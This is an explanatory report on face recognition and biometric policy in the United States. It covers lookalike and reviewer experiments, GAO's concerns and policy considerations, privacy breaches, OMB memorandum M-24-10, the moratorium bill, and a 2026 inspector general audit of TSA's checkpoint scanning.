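Argueta and colleagues tested whether lookalikes found by face recognition mislead witnesses. They had 104 participants study photos of a "suspect" until they could distinguish them from photos of other men, then view a lineup of six faces, one at a time. In most lineups, the researchers replaced the suspect with the closest match that a face recognition algorithm had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. All the men pictured were African American.

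| Gallery searched | Chose the lookalike | Chose one of five fillers | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, participants chose the lookalike only slightly more often than the average filler (8.2 percent versus 6.4 percent). With the largest gallery, they chose him more than twice as often as the average filler. In a real case, picking the lookalike can lead to an arrest, while picking a filler does little harm because police know the fillers are innocent.

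However, the experiment used only a few suspects, with one lookalike for each from every gallery, so one or two striking resemblances could account for much of the jump. The evidence on confidence is weaker. Participants who chose someone were more confident with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one, but not significantly more than with the 500-image one. Police galleries are far larger, and the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit covered about 49 million photos. If the trend continues at that scale, the risk would be greater than in the experiment.

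Reviewers also struggle with close lookalikes. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces from four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people that an algorithm could have falsely matched, and three pairs of the same person. Volunteers accepted under 10 percent of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, but over 20 percent of the false matches that would pass a strict threshold. They also failed to recognize a third of the true matches. At strict thresholds, the share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

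Strict thresholds are still useful because they leave far fewer errors, even though those errors are harder to spot. In a million comparisons of different people, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would miss roughly 90 of them. A rate of one in 100,000 produces 10, and they would miss about 2.

Trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers. But the photos were clear, and the volunteers didn't know the algorithm's result. An officer who receives a candidate from a face search usually has a worse picture and already knows that the software flagged it as a match.

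## Six concerns and five policy considerations

GAO grouped stakeholders' concerns, which included wrongful arrests and blocked benefit claims, into six areas: biased outcomes, limited understanding of how the technologies perform and affect people, data security and privacy, worsening of existing inequality, lack of transparency, and users' lack of expertise. The areas overlap, and stakeholders reached no consensus on them.

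GAO reports that "many" stakeholders raised concerns about measuring performance and effects, and about half raised concerns about privacy or data security. Only "several", meaning three to eight, raised concerns about biased treatment. That is surprisingly few for a study of disadvantaged communities, though other stakeholders may have been thinking of racial disparities when they talked about inequality.

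### Privacy and civil liberties

More accurate matching would not resolve most of the privacy concerns, and it would make surveillance more effective.

One concern is consent. An industry group told GAO that companies and agencies can collect photos without a person's explicit consent, and police don't need a suspect's consent to run a face search. Even when people are allowed to refuse, they may not feel able to because, according to one advocacy organization, they fear retaliation or the loss of housing, work or public benefits.

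The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, describes its airport face scans as voluntary. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an advocacy group, surveyed hundreds of travelers for *Comply to Fly*, and most experienced the scans as mandatory, according to the group's founder, quoted in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*. Travelers with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, also found that signs and officers' instructions often failed to make clear that the scans were optional, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

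Surveillance leaves people even less choice, since one-to-many matching can scan a whole crowd. Several stakeholders told GAO that police had used face recognition on protesters in 2020. They worried that people would avoid lawful protests because they expected the police to identify them, which is known as a chilling effect. Nobody gave GAO figures on how many people had stayed away, and they would be hard to count. Some who opposed surveillance supported biometrics for other purposes.

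Stakeholders also objected to agencies and companies reusing photos. Police can now search tens of billions of photos held by a private company or government agencies, and people who pose for a driver's license photo may not expect police to search it later. An industry association and an academic criticized a private vendor for scraping images from the internet. Scraped pictures are often poorly lit, blurred or taken from an angle, so scraping can reduce accuracy as well as privacy.

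A person can change a stolen password but not a face, so a breach can affect someone for life. In 2019, hackers obtained images from a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) pilot project in Texas. An employee of a subcontractor, Perceptics, had used an unencrypted USB drive to copy face scans to the company's network without permission. CBP failed to protect 184,000 images, and at least 19 later appeared on the dark web, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020).

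### How GAO matched considerations to concerns

| Key consideration | Concerns it could help address | Actions GAO named |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating performance | Biased outcomes; limited understanding of performance and effects | Certification, lists of approved products, common standards |
| Promoting transparency | Lack of transparency | Public notices, plain information on websites |
| Taking a risk-based approach to rules | Privacy; inequality | Alternatives to biometrics, closer monitoring, bans on some uses |
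| Instituting comprehensive privacy laws or guidance | Privacy; lack of transparency | Rules on collecting, storing and using biometric data |
| Improving training and guidance | Biased outcomes; users' lack of expertise | Training requirements, minimum accuracy standards |

GAO's pairing of policy considerations with concerns is rough. It doesn't list biased outcomes among the concerns that risk-based rules could address, even though NIST officials told GAO that one-to-many matching generally carries a higher risk of errors from unequal performance than one-to-one matching. Restricting one-to-many searches should therefore reduce biased outcomes too.

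For every policy consideration except privacy law, GAO pointed to Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House Office of Management and Budget had issued less than a month earlier. The memorandum set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affects people's rights. Its definition of such AI generally covered police face and iris matching, biometric checks at the border, and decisions about government benefits. It didn't bind private companies or local police departments, such as the one in Detroit that arrested Porcha Woodruff.

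It also lacked the permanence of a statute, because the White House can withdraw memoranda and executive orders without Congress's approval. The same applies to three executive orders that GAO cited: 14110 on safe AI, 14091 on bias in new technologies, and 14074, which ordered a study of police use of biometrics.

A department's internal rules can be just as uncertain. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Directive 026-11 on face recognition in September 2023. By May 2025, its status was so unclear that the oversight board's staff recommended that DHS confirm the directive still applied or adopt a similar policy, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The staff also found that DHS's chief privacy officer had never done the review of TSA's face recognition that the directive required.

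### Evaluation

DHS officials told GAO that vendors sometimes decline to join tests because their products can't connect to the testing software. Face recognition companies generally know the requirements, but makers of other biometric products often don't. This may help explain why there is so little evidence on iris and voice recognition. GAO suggested guidance to help vendors design products for standardized testing.

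It also suggested that federal agencies fund independent certification and encourage lists of approved products. Governments could then require their agencies to buy from these lists, or reward them for doing so. Vendors that refused testing would lose sales, which would give them a stronger reason to take part than an invitation would.

A certifier needs an agreed way to measure differences between groups, and the choice of measure can change the result. In the General Services Administration's study, one product rejected more than half of all applicants, yet no group fell outside the study's "equitable" range. When GAO published its report, an International Organization for Standardization committee was drafting a standard for measuring such differences. DHS officials expected the standard in 2024 and said it would define terms such as ethnicity and provide consistent ways to measure skin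 tone. In 2024, the National Academies recommended broader, industry-wide standards for reporting the accuracy of face recognition products, including how accuracy varies between groups.

M-24-10 required agencies to test AI under real-world conditions if it affected people's rights. It also required an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. An independent evaluator had to check that the system worked appropriately, but could do so by reviewing documents, which is weaker than running new tests.

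Evaluation also does little good if nobody has to act on the results. A rule requiring agencies to correct large differences, or stop using the software, would have made it harder for British police chiefs to abandon their higher threshold.

### Transparency

Twenty-four of 35 stakeholders complained about the lack of published performance data, which is only part of the transparency problem. Several stakeholders told GAO that the public often learns of problems through Freedom of Information Act requests, after an agency has started using a system. One advocacy organization said it was difficult to find out from police whether they had used face recognition in a particular case. Three vendors said they gave performance information to customers, but none said they gave it to the public.

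GAO suggested that organizations post clear information on their websites and notices where they collect biometric data. M-24-10 required federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses in plain language, and to notify people a system was likely to affect. An inventory can show that an agency uses face recognition, but it need not state how often the system fails for Black women or elderly people. So it wouldn't provide the performance data that those 24 stakeholders said was missing.

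DHS has published more about its systems since GAO's report. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*, DHS said in January 2025 that it deletes US citizens' face images within 12 hours and often keeps noncitizens' images for up to 14 days. People can opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement, including at airports.

The oversight board's staff still found gaps four months later. TSA had not published a single comprehensive assessment of how its face recognition affects privacy, Biometric Update reported. TSA also hadn't published a schedule for privacy reviews or promised to disclose their results, according to EPIC. The Record reported that TSA could keep images for up to 24 hours in some cases. The 12-hour and 24-hour limits may apply to different systems, but travelers can't easily tell.

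### Risk-based rules and the moratorium bill

GAO proposed matching rules to the severity of the risk. For lower-risk uses, such as checking a benefit claimant's identity, it suggested an equivalent alternative to biometrics, instructions in several languages, and a way to opt out. These measures would help applicants who lack a smartphone or fail the selfie check, as long as the alternative doesn't involve a long wait.

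The uses that most threaten people's liberty are often the hardest to opt out of. A suspect can't decline a police face search, and an innocent person whose photo is in the searched database usually doesn't know the search happened. For such cases, GAO suggested closer monitoring, or a ban where the harm to society is too great relative to the benefits. M-24-10 required agencies to stop using a system if its risks were unacceptable and they couldn't reduce those risks enough.

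New York State has already banned face recognition in schools. One school began using it in 2016 without telling parents, which eventually led to a lawsuit. In December 2020, a state law temporarily banned biometric identification in schools and ordered a study. After the study came out in 2023, the state education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using face recognition. Schools may still use other biometric technologies, such as fingerprint scanners, if they consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' support.

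The National Academies supported restrictions on particular uses of face recognition. GAO reports that they considered a ban on all use under any condition impractical, not necessarily desirable to everyone, and implausible as policy.

A bill now before Congress would restrict government use much more broadly than New York did. Three representatives and two senators reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on September 25, 2026. It would prohibit federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance technologies (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Congress would have to explicitly authorize any federal system (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). States would have to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants (Mills,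 *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, 2026).

The case for the bill rests largely on bias and wrongful arrests. Mills points to two lawsuits that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in 2026 over false matches in Maryland and Florida. The grant condition matters because local police made most of the known wrongful arrests, and a ban that covered only federal use would not stop those arrests.

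In 2023, stakeholders gave GAO arguments against such broad measures. Several warned against treating all biometric uses alike, and one said that doing so could discourage beneficial uses that carry little risk. CBP officials said their systems help keep terrorists and criminals out of the general population. A local government official said face recognition could help first responders identify an unconscious person and find their medical history.

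The National Academies' objection to a total ban applies only partly to the bill, because the bill targets government use and Congress could still authorize particular systems. The bill would still make agencies justify even low-risk systems to Congress one at a time. Supporters may intend this, but GAO's approach would let agencies keep low-risk uses without a new law for each.

### Privacy law

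GAO first asked Congress to strengthen consumer privacy law in 2013, and repeated the request in later reports on face recognition. By March 2024, members had introduced several bills, but Congress had enacted none that met the request. In most contexts, federal law did not explicitly address how companies may use or share biometric data. Health care was an exception because federal medical privacy rules cover identifiable biometric information. The Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2023 it committed to doing so for biometrics.

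States have filled some of the gap. GAO lists privacy laws in 14 states, including a biometric data law that Illinois passed in 2008. The laws differ on how long companies may keep data and when companies are liable. One stakeholder said that vendors operating nationwide struggle to follow them all, which gives industry its own reason to support a federal law. EPIC's *GAO reports more negatives than positives to police use of facial recognition* also uses GAO's findings to argue for one. Outside the United States, New Zealand has adopted a privacy code specifically for biometric processing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

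A stronger consumer privacy law would mainly bind companies that deal with consumers. It might not cover data the government collects, which can be just as exposed.

### The 2026 airport audit

TSA's checkpoint machines compare a traveler's live photo with the one on a driver's license or passport. By April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 of them at over 250 airports, according to CaraComp's *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

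In November 2024, Senator Jeff Merkley asked DHS's inspector general to examine TSA's use of facial recognition (DHS OIG, 2025). The resulting audit examined whether the technology improves security and protects passengers' privacy (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology*). The inspector general published a summary on September 15, 2026.

The routine safeguards worked, and TSA deleted passengers' photos promptly. However, Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026) reports that the machines' vendor could extract passport and license images during repairs or upgrades without TSA's knowledge. TSA had no policy on this, kept no record of when data left the system, and could not confirm that the vendor deleted its copies, and nobody told the passengers. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly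 Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that the audit called this a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy.

Opting out may not have helped, because travelers who refuse a face scan still have to show identification, and the images at issue were pictures of identity documents. The promise to delete live photos quickly is accurate but doesn't cover the copies.

The problem resembles the 2019 breach, in which a CBP subcontractor also copied images without the agency's permission. The airport finding concerns missing controls rather than a known leak, but without records TSA would struggle to prove that no leak occurred. TSA agreed with the inspector general's three recommendations on the vendor, all of which were still open when CaraComp described the audit in October.

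A separate audit found weaknesses in TSA's wider computer systems that could let an attacker enter its networks and reach sensitive information (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*). This was not an audit of the face-scanning program.

The inspector general also ran covert tests to see whether the checkpoint technology catches fake IDs and persons of interest. This is the kind of operational testing that GAO found lacking, but the detailed results are classified. Bureaucracy Times reports that TSA rejected one of the six recommendations from this part of the audit. Secrecy about how to defeat a checkpoint is reasonable, but it keeps the public from weighing the security benefit against the loss of privacy.

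A Senate bill, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025, would require a non-biometric option at every checkpoint and limit how long TSA keeps data. It has supporters in both parties but had not left committee by September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The time limit would work only for copies TSA knows about, so the agency would also need to record every extraction and verify deletion.

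### Training and minimum standards

In 2023, GAO found that seven federal law enforcement agencies had started using face recognition services without requiring staff training. No federal law or regulation required specific training for Justice or DHS employees who use the technology in criminal investigations. By February 2024, the FBI and CBP had not carried out GAO's training recommendations.

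M-24-10 required agencies to give the people who operate AI systems periodic training tailored to each system. The Department of Justice has also published best practices for police at every level of government, in the report that Executive Order 14074 required, but local forces can ignore them. The best practices focus on face recognition because detailed guidelines already exist for fingerprints, irises and DNA.

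Training could probably correct some mistakes easily. For example, a short course could teach investigators to treat a match only as an investigative lead. Teaching people to distinguish close lookalikes is likely to be much harder.

State benefit agencies need guidance too. Two of them told GAO that the Department of Labor had given them little help introducing biometrics. In July 2023, the department sent states a letter warning that the technology could disadvantage some claimants and suggesting ways to monitor this.

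GAO also raised the possibility of federal guidance directing users to choose algorithms that meet minimum accuracy standards, which one stakeholder compared to safety standards for cars. Such standards would have to limit differences in error rates between groups as well as average error rates. They would also have to cover the threshold, the similarity score required to declare a match, because a police force could otherwise buy an approved algorithm and set the threshold low enough to produce more false matches.
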